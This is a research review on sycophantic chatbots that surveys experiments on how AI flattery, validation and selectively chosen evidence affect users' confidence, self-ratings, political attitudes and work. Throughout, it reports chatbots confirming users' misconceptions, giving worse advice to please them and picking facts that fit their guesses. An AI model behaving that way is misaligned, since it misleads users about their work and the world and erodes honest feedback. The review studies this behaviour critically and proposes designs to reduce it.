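A chatbot's approval could also affect how much effort people are willing to make with others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with a total of 3,075 people who discussed personal problems. The studies compared a sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's views, with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both had the same instructions about tone. This comparison isolates the effect of affirmation better than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on validation, which had no neutral group.

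People felt that the sycophantic chatbot recognised their strengths and validated them more than the neutral one did (d = 0.73), though it gave no better information. In another study, 592 people talked with one of the chatbots and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

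The study measured only what people expected, and it concerned the effort of being understood rather than effort on a task. But the feeling of having talked enough could affect what a student does with a draft essay. If a chatbot's approval makes her feel that the essay has had enough attention, she may not show it to a teacher who would have found its flaws. An experiment could test this by letting students ask for a second opinion.

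The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot talked with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and said they were more likely to follow its advice. This may not mean they were more motivated, since a chatbot that agrees with people will often advise them to do what they had already planned.

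Three weeks of affirmation did not noticeably change how people saw themselves. Compared with the neutral group, they were no more certain of their views and did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person (d = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly higher relative to people they knew (d = 0.11), but that difference could be due to chance. Affirming people's views on a family quarrel is a weak test of whether praise makes them feel capable, but the result counts against the idea that a chatbot's approval steadily improves self-image.

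People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think this was because these participants felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. That explanation is less secure than the difference in satisfaction, because it relies on correlations between participants' feelings rather than a randomised comparison.

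In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Approval evidently makes people want to keep talking to a chatbot, but that doesn't mean they work harder on a task such as writing an essay.

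## Does a flattering chatbot make people overrate themselves?

A flattering chatbot may make people overrate themselves, but the evidence is indirect. In one set of experiments, people who discussed politics with a validating chatbot became slightly surer of their views and rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. But the chatbot validated their opinions rather than praising their work. People can also overestimate how well they did with an AI's help even without deliberate flattery. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to receive praise from a modern chatbot and then compared their estimated scores with their actual scores.

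### Talking politics with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

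- A validating chatbot had instructions to affirm the person's views on gun control.
- A disagreeing chatbot had instructions to question those views and suggest other perspectives.
- An unprompted chatbot discussed gun control without special instructions.
- A control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

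The effects were small. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Iyer names the comparison group only for this last figure, but it is probably the same for the other two. If so, the two chatbots' effects on extremity differed by about five points, and nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeing one. Without the control group, the researchers could have attributed the whole difference to validation and nearly doubled its apparent effect.

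The unprompted chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would. Their second experiment had a similar design, with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

A smaller experiment also suggests that challenging people can lower their confidence. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. People who got the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who got the same model without special instructions. Which version people got made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. Everyone talked with a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary version raised anyone's confidence.

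Certainty about a political view is closest to overprecision, which means being too sure that one is right, while a more extreme attitude isn't a form of overconfidence. But whether governments should restrict guns is partly a question of values, so nobody can calculate how sure a person should be. The experiments show that validation makes people surer, but they don't show that it makes them too sure. The same limit applies to the study by Cheng and colleagues, in which validation strengthened people's sense of being in the right in a quarrel.

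### Feeling better than average

Rathje and colleagues also found that validating chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. This result bears most directly on how people see themselves, and it concerns overplacement, or ranking oneself too high compared with others.

Some people who rank their intelligence above average are right. But random assignment should give each group roughly the same mix of people, and a chat about gun control is unlikely to change anyone's intelligence. If one group rates itself higher afterwards, the conversation has probably changed people's opinion of their intelligence. For people who had underrated themselves, the new rating may be more accurate.

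The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect or specify whether the comparison was with the control chatbot or the disagreeing one. If it was with the disagreeing one, the gap could have come mostly from that chatbot lowering people's opinions of themselves.

In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot didn't significantly raise people's ratings of themselves, which is another reason for caution. Participants discussed personal problems rather than politics, and perhaps politics matters more to how people see their own intelligence. The effect in the political experiments could also have been brief.

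It isn't obvious why agreement about abortion should make people feel more intelligent. The chatbot may have complimented them, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that chatbots often call people's opinions insightful. Or people may have taken the agreement as a sign that they reason well. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, and people have little reason to discount approval from a source they consider impartial.

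### One-sided facts and validation

The validating chatbots both approved of people's views and supplied facts that supported them. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting both the validating and the disagreeing chatbots into versions that gave facts about the issue and versions that only validated or disagreed. They also used three models, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and dropped the unprompted chatbot.

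When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked with the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with the disagreeing one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, and that validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

If compliments work like validation, then praise alone might please people without changing what they believe. This would fit Kwang and Swann's finding that people who think badly of themselves can enjoy praise without accepting what it implies about them. It would also mean that a chatbot could mislead people without complimenting them, by mentioning only the facts that favor them.

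But praising someone's work differs from validating their political view. "You've clearly thought about this" contains no information about gun control, so it gives people no reason to change their minds about it. "This is an excellent essay" is a statement about what a student is trying to judge. If she trusts the chatbot, the compliment is evidence, and she may use it as the participants used the facts. The third experiment is therefore better evidence of how compliments affect people's views of the world than of how they affect their self-assessments. The researchers also didn't attribute the higher self-ratings to either facts or validation in their abstract.

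### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

Beliefs about a computer program are easier to check than beliefs about abortion. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted wine quality. The students knew the basics of the subject but were not experts.

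Each student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with an ordinary one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. Before using the chatbot, they wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, so that they would ask about their own theories. An open request for help would have given the chatbot nothing to agree with.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A second AI model, which had the solutions, checked students' messages for misconceptions and passed the result to the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot usually corrected misconceptions without being asked to, while the sycophantic one had instructions to support the student's view.

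| | Sycophantic chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program (0% = as faulty as before, 100% = all planted errors fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of the work in which students followed bad advice | 47.4% | 3% |
| Students' agreement that they had improved the program | Lower | Higher |

All three differences were statistically significant. Students brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on both about equally, but the sycophantic one confirmed their mistakes, and they then built on them. One student spent several turns fixing irrelevant code the chatbot had supplied, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

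This is strong evidence that agreement can harm someone's work, at least over 15 minutes, but weak evidence about praise. Bo and colleagues set out to vary agreement, not flattery, and even in their example of the ordinary chatbot, the correction begins with "Great idea". The sycophantic chatbot also gave worse answers to questions based on a misconception. When GPT-4o compared the two chatbots' replies to such questions, it rated the ordinary one more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one 23%. Bad advice could explain the students' poor results even if their opinions of themselves never changed.

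#### Were the students too sure of themselves?

Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program on a scale from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). Bo and colleagues counted a rating as positive if the student leaned towards the right answer and negative otherwise, then averaged the ratings. Their statistical model implies that the sycophantic chatbot lowered this average by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less often, but only by about 4 points among frequent users. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly.

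Bo and colleagues describe this as a difference in calibration, but their score can reward overprecision. Suppose two students each get nine of the 12 statements right. One pushes the slider all the way every time and scores 50, while the other pushes it halfway and scores 25. The first student scores higher despite being completely certain every time and wrong a quarter of the time.

Bo and colleagues' results are more informative when broken down by students' initial beliefs. When students started with a mistaken belief, the ordinary chatbot significantly improved it, while the sycophantic chatbot neither improved it nor made students significantly surer of it. The results show more clearly that sycophancy left misconceptions uncorrected than that it can reinforce them, as the researchers say.

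The students' self-assessments don't suggest that the chatbot's agreement made them overrate their work either. After using the sycophantic chatbot, they were less inclined to think they had improved the program, and they had in fact improved it less. They did not say that it had made them significantly more confident in their ideas, or that they had learned more from it. But the program displayed its own performance scores, so students could see whether their repairs had worked, which someone asking a chatbot about a short story can't do. With only 24 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on confidence.

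#### Did they notice?

Most students didn't notice the sycophancy. In interviews afterwards, seven of the 24 described a related difference between the chatbots, such as one being more agreeable. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Some students blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. An agreeable chatbot could therefore make people underrate their ability if it leads them into mistakes and they blame themselves.

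The readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues did tell flattering and challenging conversations apart. They were rating someone else's conversation, whereas the students were trying to fix a program. People who can recognise sycophancy when they look for it may still miss it when they are busy.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users wrote about sycophancy and found that many thought the flattery irritating rather than harmful. About 0.26% worried that it gives people an inflated sense of their own importance. Users' own accounts are a poor measure of how often this happens, because people who overrate themselves usually don't know it.

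### Overestimation when nobody is flattering anyone

People also misjudge their performance when an AI simply helps them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored about three points higher than a reference population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study, with 452 people, had similar results.

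In most tests, people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this effect disappeared when people used AI. Participants who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

The study examined help from AI and did not vary praise. Fluent explanations may have made wrong answers look right. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that people lose more than they realise by stopping after one prompt. Someone who accepts the first answer is unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

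Whatever its cause, this overestimation makes surveys about flattery hard to interpret. Suppose a university finds that students who often show their essays to a chatbot expect higher marks than they get. The chatbot's praise may have misled them, but its help could have done so too, because a student whose essay reads more smoothly than anything she could write alone might expect a better mark even without praise. Only an experiment that gives everyone the same help and varies the praise could separate the two effects.

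AI use doesn't always lead people to overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a test where their predictions could be off by up to 6 points in either direction. On average, they underestimated their scores. The underestimate averaged 0.93 points for people without AI and 0.53 for people with an ordinary AI assistant. The errors did not differ significantly across the study's five groups. Comparing only these two groups would give a result close to the usual threshold for significance, but that test would be unreliable because the two groups were picked after seeing the results.

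The same study measured whether people were more confident when they were right. People were surer of a correct answer than of one of their own incorrect answers about 75% of the time without AI and 70% with it, counting ties as half. This difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

Question difficulty might explain why one study found overestimation and the other underestimation, since Moore and Healy found the same contrast between hard and easy quizzes without any AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, also describes errors in both directions.

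### More confidence, and sometimes more accuracy

Advice from an AI can also make people surer of particular answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Answering when one should admit ignorance is a form of overprecision, though here it came from advice rather than praise.

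But higher confidence can be justified. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to divide money with a stranger or where the stock market was heading. After people said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

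Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it, and was more flattering than critical on all 30 tasks. Yet the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to it than if they hadn't used a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the choices to move further apart.

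People who used the ordinary chatbot were also more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. They were more accurate on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Their extra confidence counts as overprecision only if it exceeded what the improvement in accuracy justified. Checking this requires measuring confidence and accuracy on a common scale, such as the percentage chance of being right. This comparison isn't possible for decisions that depend on taste or values.

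Choices converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, but they weren't significantly further apart than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made critical information easier to accept. They think even a biased adviser helped people by mentioning facts and considerations they had overlooked.

The benefit depends on the chatbot having something useful to add. In the rule-discovery experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people became more confident but got no closer to the right answer.

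### Praise for work of known quality

A direct test would assign praise at random, measure the quality of each person's work, and ask each person to estimate its score. Researchers have done parts of this test. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared a chatbot's praise with the quality of the work it praised, but their users were invented, so there were no self-assessments to measure.

In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, participants had to type their own first drafts of complaints about noisy neighbours and the wrong headphones. Another AI model graded every draft from 0 to 5, with no information about which chatbot the writer had used or whether the draft was first or final. If participants also guessed the grades of their first and final drafts, the same experiment could show whether a sycophantic chatbot leads people to overrate their writing, though the chatbots would still differ in criticism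 as well as praise.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues on job application letters comes closest to answering this question. The positive summary led writers to rate their own effort and their revised letters more highly, but independent raters saw no difference in the letters' quality.

This still doesn't show that the summary caused overestimation. The writers and the raters used different scales, so nobody can say whether the self-ratings were too high. The harsh criticism may have made people underrate their letters, in which case the summary could have made their opinions more accurate. The self-ratings also combined effort with quality, and the summary was only partly praise.

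With older software, Miura and Nittono asked students to estimate their own performance and could check the answers. Flattery made no difference to the estimates, but the students had already seen most of their results. Flattery might have more influence when people have no other evidence of how well they did, as with a poem or a business idea, but a true score is also hardest to establish in those cases.

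Researchers could avoid that difficulty by using work that is easy to score but hard for the participant to judge, such as a translation into a language the participant is still learning. They would also need to ask participants separately to estimate their score, their rank and how sure they are.

### How long would the effect last?

The political experiments measured people's attitudes just before and after a short conversation, and the students who repaired programs answered questions as soon as each session ended, so these results can't show whether an inflated opinion lasts until the next day.

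Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best longer-term evidence, with about ten conversations per participant. By the end, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were no surer than the neutral group. They would have been about 40 points surer if each conversation had permanently added four points of certainty, the amount one conversation added in the experiment on gun control. Either the effect fades between conversations, or repeated validation stops adding to it, or it doesn't occur when people discuss personal problems.

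How long a compliment influences someone's opinion of their own work probably also depends on what they learn afterward. A student who overrates her essay may get a mark that corrects her a few days later, but someone who writes a novel with a chatbot and shows it to nobody could believe the praise for years. An experiment could test this by asking participants for a second estimate a week later, after showing half of them their real scores.

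## Why would praise that is given to almost everyone still raise confidence?

Praise can make people too confident simply because they overestimate how selective it is. When a chatbot writes that a student's draft is excellent, she learns something about the draft's quality only if the chatbot is less likely to write that about a poor one. She rarely sees its replies to poor drafts, so she has to guess how often it praises them, and even a reasonable guess can be wrong.

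### What a compliment is worth as evidence

Suppose a chatbot praises 90% of good drafts and 70% of poor ones. The student thinks her draft is as likely to be good as poor. Out of 100 good drafts and 100 poor ones, the chatbot praises 90 good and 70 poor. After hearing praise, she should therefore put the chance that hers is good at

90 / (90 + 70) = 56%.

But suppose she imagines a stricter critic, who praises 80% of good drafts and 20% of poor ones. She then reaches

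80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

Both calculations use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. She isn't vain, and her reasoning is correct, but she ends up 24 percentage points too confident because she started from a mistaken belief about the critic.

The strength of praise as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. The chatbot is about 1.3 times as likely to praise a good draft as a poor one, while the imagined critic is four times as likely. If a chatbot praised 99% of both good and poor drafts, the ratio would be 1 and its praise, however warm, would be no evidence of a draft's quality.

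When a chatbot praises most drafts, a student learns more from getting no praise than from getting it. If the chatbot withholds praise from 10 of 100 good drafts and 30 of 100 poor ones, a student who gets none should lower her estimate that her draft is good from 50% to 25%. Praise should raise that estimate by only six points.

The mistake also raises the writers' average confidence. If all 200 writers mistake the chatbot for the stricter critic, the 160 who get praise think there is an 80% chance that their draft is good, and the other 40 think there is a 20% chance. The average is 68%, although only half of the drafts are good. If the writers knew the chatbot's true rates of praise, the average would be 50%.

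These rates are invented, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that chatbots' praise varies far less than the merit of what people write. More praise makes the error worse. If three such chatbots independently praised the student's draft, she should be 68% sure that it is good, but she would be 98% sure if she treated their praise like the stricter critic's. She would learn even less from asking the same chatbot three times, because its replies to one draft are likely to resemble each other.

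### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths describe a similar error in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, but in their model the chatbot gives examples instead of compliments. A user looks for a pattern and tells the chatbot her guess. An impartial chatbot would ignore the guess and show examples of the true pattern, and with enough of them she would find it. The sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit her guess, and she treats them as if they had been chosen impartially.

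Suppose she wants to find a rule about sets of three numbers and has two candidates. Ten triples fit a narrow rule. A hundred triples fit a wider rule, including those ten. She thinks both rules equally likely and guesses the narrow one, so the chatbot shows her one of the ten. If the chatbot had picked at random from the triples that fit the true rule, this one would have had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the wider rule. She therefore raises her belief in the narrow rule to

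(0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 0.050 / 0.055 = 91%.

A second triple from the ten raises her confidence to 99%. But the chatbot would have shown her one of those ten whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing about which rule is true, and her confidence should still be 50%.

Across many users, the average belief does stay at 50%. If users pick their guesses in line with their own beliefs, half guess the narrow rule and all of them end up at 91%, or 10/11. The other half guess the wider rule, and the chatbot shows them any of the hundred triples. One time in ten the triple also fits the narrow rule, which takes them to 10/11 as well. Nine times in ten it doesn't, and their belief in the narrow rule drops to zero. The average is

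0.5 × 10/11 + 0.5 × (1/10 × 10/11 + 9/10 × 0) = 5/11 + 0.5/11 = 50%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of rules and any number of rounds. A survey that recorded only average belief would show no effect from the chatbot, even though every user had become surer of one rule or the other. If the wider rule is true, nine out of ten users of an impartial chatbot would learn from their first triple that the narrow rule is wrong. The sycophantic chatbot never shows this to users who keep guessing the narrow rule.

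### An experiment with number rules

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960. In Wason's version, people tested a guess by proposing their own triples, mostly ones that fit it. In the new version, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples.

All 557 participants started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they wrote down what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" had too narrow a rule, and another triple such as 8-10-12 would seem to confirm it.

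| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random triples of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validated the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | Graph only |
| Showed triples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the task with no further instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

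People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The two groups' changes in confidence differed by 62 points, almost entirely because confidence fell in the random group. The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly, but about 94% of its users ended with a wrong rule, so they had become more confident in a mistake that random triples would have made them doubt.

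The "agreeable" chatbot comes closest to testing praise. It had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which triples to show. About a dozen people in that group found the rule, compared with half a dozen in the default group, and with roughly 100 people in each, chance could easily produce that difference. Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of this group's change in confidence against the others. Its average change was no higher than the +9.5 among people who saw fitting triples, which was the largest rise in any group. No two groups saw the same triples with and without compliments, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the compliments.

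One of the main predictions also failed. People who saw triples that fit their guesses should have discovered the rule less often than people who saw triples that contradicted them, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Perhaps a triple that contradicts one guess suggests another that is nearly as narrow. For example, someone who gives up "increases by 2" after seeing 2-8-14 may switch to "increases in equal steps". Random triples rule out many such guesses at once.

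Batista and Griffiths also call the default chatbot and the one that showed fitting triples statistically equivalent. But their test for discovery rates ruled out only differences larger than about 12 percentage points, which is twice the default group's rate. They don't report how often the default chatbot's triples fit people's guesses, so the similar results are only indirect evidence that both chatbots chose examples in the same way.

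Dropout also differed between the groups. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting triples. People may have left because the random triples frustrated them. But dropout can't account for the main result, because even if everyone who left had ended as confident as they began, the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

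### Do people learn to discount praise?

The student in the first example would avoid her mistake if she knew how freely the chatbot praises people. Even young children can use such information. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed people videos of two teachers commenting on a child's six tracings of shapes, three neat and three poor. One teacher called all six great, while the other praised only the neat ones and called the rest okay.

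Forty children aged four and five each made two tracings. They then heard that a teacher who praised everything had called one of them great, and that a more selective teacher had called the other great. The tracings were in envelopes, so the children couldn't check. When asked which was their best, 72.5% chose the one the selective teacher had praised. In a similar test with another child's tracings, 87.2% of 86 adults did the same. A third experiment replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the three poor tracings. Most of the 23 four-year-olds still preferred the teacher whose praise matched the quality of the tracings, so they weren't simply trusting whoever praised least.

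These participants had just watched each teacher judge six tracings whose quality they could see. Chatbot users mostly see praise for their own work, which they can't judge. A student whose last ten essays all got compliments can't tell whether she writes well or the chatbot praises everybody. She could find out by submitting an essay she knows is bad.

Some people do discount praise that is given to everyone. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 1.29% of the discussions were about lost trust, with users complaining that ChatGPT's feedback meant nothing once it validated everything. One user had been "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. However, these complaints came from people who had noticed the sycophancy.

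Experiments suggest that people often respond to agreement with trust rather than suspicion. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people had more confidence in a chatbot's competence and integrity when it took their side. In a study by Bo and colleagues, one student repairing programs ignored a direct correction from the less sycophantic of two chatbots, then rated it unreliable because it had contradicted a theory the student still held. This can happen without vanity, because to someone who is fairly sure of a theory, a source that confirms it looks more accurate and one that contradicts it looks less so. People who judge a critic by their own opinions will therefore find it hard to tell when the critic is too kind.

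#### Subtracting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think that many users correct for sycophancy. In their model, a chatbot's advice equals what its information supports plus a slant towards the user's view, and the user subtracts the slant she expects. Suppose the chatbot's information supports a mark of 65 for an essay, but it gives 75. A student who expects no flattery believes the 75, while one who expects ten marks of flattery takes the essay to be worth 65. If a new version adds fifteen marks instead of ten, the second student still subtracts ten and arrives at 70, so only the five marks she didn't expect mislead her.

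The model fits two of their results. When the chatbot was more slanted than people were used to, the choices of people with opposite leanings moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer together, instead of 0.22. Choices also converged less among people who used AI less than once a week, who have had fewer chances to learn how much it flatters. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at getting useful information from a chatbot.

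A student can correct for inflated praise only if good and poor essays still get different replies. If she knows the chatbot adds ten marks to every essay, she can subtract them, but if it calls nearly every essay excellent, she can't recover the difference between good and poor ones. In the first example, even if she knew exactly how often the chatbot praises good and poor essays, a compliment would leave her no more than 56% sure that hers was good. Discounting the praise corrects her overconfidence but doesn't give her useful feedback.

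Occasional flattery may also be harder to discount than constant flattery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Each user began undecided about a factual question and gave an opinion in every round. The chatbot replied with one piece of evidence, either chosen impartially or selected to support that opinion and made up if necessary. When every reply was sycophantic and users didn't suspect it, half of them became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

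Simulated users made far fewer errors when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and worked out from its replies how often it was. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still made more errors than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the chatbot. A chatbot that could cite only true facts misled these wary users more than one that made things up, probably because they found selective use of facts harder to detect than invention. Even perfectly calibrated users are occasionally wrong when they are 99% certain. The simulation included no praise and no real people, so it can show only that intelligence and a general suspicion of flattery may not be enough to prevent errors.

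#### Warning people

Telling real users about sycophancy changed their view of the chatbot more clearly than their view of themselves. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot to discuss a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

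Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, but neither significantly reduced their belief that they had been in the right (d = −0.08 and −0.09). This seems to count against the idea that validation persuades people because they take it as evidence, since evidence from a less objective source should persuade them less.

But the warnings lowered perceived objectivity by only about 0.11 standard deviations, so one would expect at most a small change in people's belief that they were in the right about the quarrel. The margins of error allow a reduction in that belief of up to 0.2, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting, so the result is inconclusive by their own criterion. The warnings also didn't say how often the chatbot sides with people who are wrong, which people would need to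 know to discount its approval correctly.

### Compliments and selected evidence

A number triple is a fact that people can easily check against a rule, but a student told "This is excellent" has to decide how much that opinion is worth. The rule-discovery experiment may therefore be weak evidence about compliments. In the third experiment of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, one-sided facts, not validation, made people surer of their views. Similarly, when Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of the conversations in their study, people's choices followed the balance of arguments most closely and flattery least, though the researchers didn't vary these features separately.

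In feedback on someone's work, the two often come together. Suppose a chatbot quotes the three best paragraphs of an essay, explains accurately what is good about each, and doesn't mention the four that make no sense. If the student assumes the chatbot picked the paragraphs at random, the praise suggests that nearly the whole essay is good. Such specific praise resembles the triples much more closely than "Great job!" does, and it may mislead more people because they can check each compliment and find it correct.

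### Mistaken evidence or wishful thinking?

People might also accept praise because they enjoy it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite experiments, including one by Eil and Rao, in which people gave more weight to good news about themselves than to bad news. This tendency is the part of self-enhancement that changes beliefs, and it would lead to the same overconfidence as misjudging how selectively the chatbot gives praise.

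Resistance to praise doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose two students imagine the stricter critic, and one is 20% sure that her draft is good while the other is 80% sure. By Bayes' rule, a compliment should raise the first student's confidence to 50% and the second's to 94%. The first student still doubts her draft, as people with a low opinion of themselves often do, but she needn't have any wish to protect her self-image.

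The explanations predict different effects when the praise is for someone else's work. If students misjudge how readily a chatbot gives praise, its praise should raise their opinion of a stranger's essay as much as their opinion of their own, provided they were equally unsure of both. If they believe what pleases them, it should raise their opinion of their own essay more.

The two explanations also differ on what happens when students learn the chatbot's true rates of praise. If students had only misjudged those rates, their confidence should drop from 80% to about 56% if they were praised, and rise slightly, from 20% to 25%, if they weren't. If students believe what they like to hear, their confidence should stay well above 56% after praise, and they should find reasons to ignore a lack of it.

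The closest evidence comes from experiments with the animal-guessing game of the 1990s, and it is mixed. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, praise raised players' self-ratings even when the experimenters had told them it was meaningless. A mistaken belief about how the critic gives praise can't explain this unless the players forgot or disbelieved what they were told. But when Miura and Nittono told players that the messages were random, praise did not significantly raise their self-ratings.

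Both explanations could be right, because a student who is enjoying a compliment has little reason to ask what the chatbot writes about bad essays. Researchers could test this by offering to show students its replies to other people's poor drafts before the students estimate their own marks. Students who only want to know how good their drafts are should accept, while those who want to keep the compliment might decline.

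## Can machine praise encourage people without misleading them?

Machine praise can probably encourage people without misleading them, because friendlier wording has made people feel more capable even when the feedback also contained harsh criticism. But no published experiment seems to have given people warm, accurate feedback from a chatbot and then measured both whether they kept working and whether they judged their own work correctly. Designers have several options, some much better tested than others.

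| Design | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Match praise to the quality of the work | Chatbots' replies, but not their effect on users |
| Praise specific features or the process | Mostly software that sorts human tutors' praise by type |
| Combine a warm tone with accurate content | Users, but only parts of the combination |
| Remove compliments | Users, though other things usually changed too |
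| Say that the feedback comes from an AI | Users |

### Matching praise to the work

At present, a chatbot's praise can depend on how users say they feel about a piece of work. Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Another AI model judged which comments were more positive. Excluding ties, adding "I really like" made the feedback more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, "I wrote" in 79.5%, and "I really dislike" in only 2.2%. If the remarks had made no difference, all three figures would have been about 50%.

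Instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement changed these figures to 65.2%, 64.4% and 7.1%, so a short instruction reduces the problem but does not remove it. The percentages measure how often the feedback shifted, not how far.

Developers could also use the score devised by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which compares a reply's praise with what the person's contribution and expected ability warrant. It generally agreed with two schoolteachers who had no part in designing it. In pairs of replies where a teacher had called only one excessive, the score was higher for that reply 84% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple total of the praise.

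But a chatbot that followed the formula would praise a student more if it expected less of her. If two students wrote the same essay and compared their feedback, the one who received more praise might conclude that the chatbot had a low opinion of her. She also couldn't tell from the praise what mark to expect, because the amount of praise would depend on how far she had exceeded the chatbot's expectations. The chatbot could reduce both problems by making the comparison explicit, for example by saying, "This is much clearer than your last draft, but it would probably still get a C."

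### Specific praise and praise for the process

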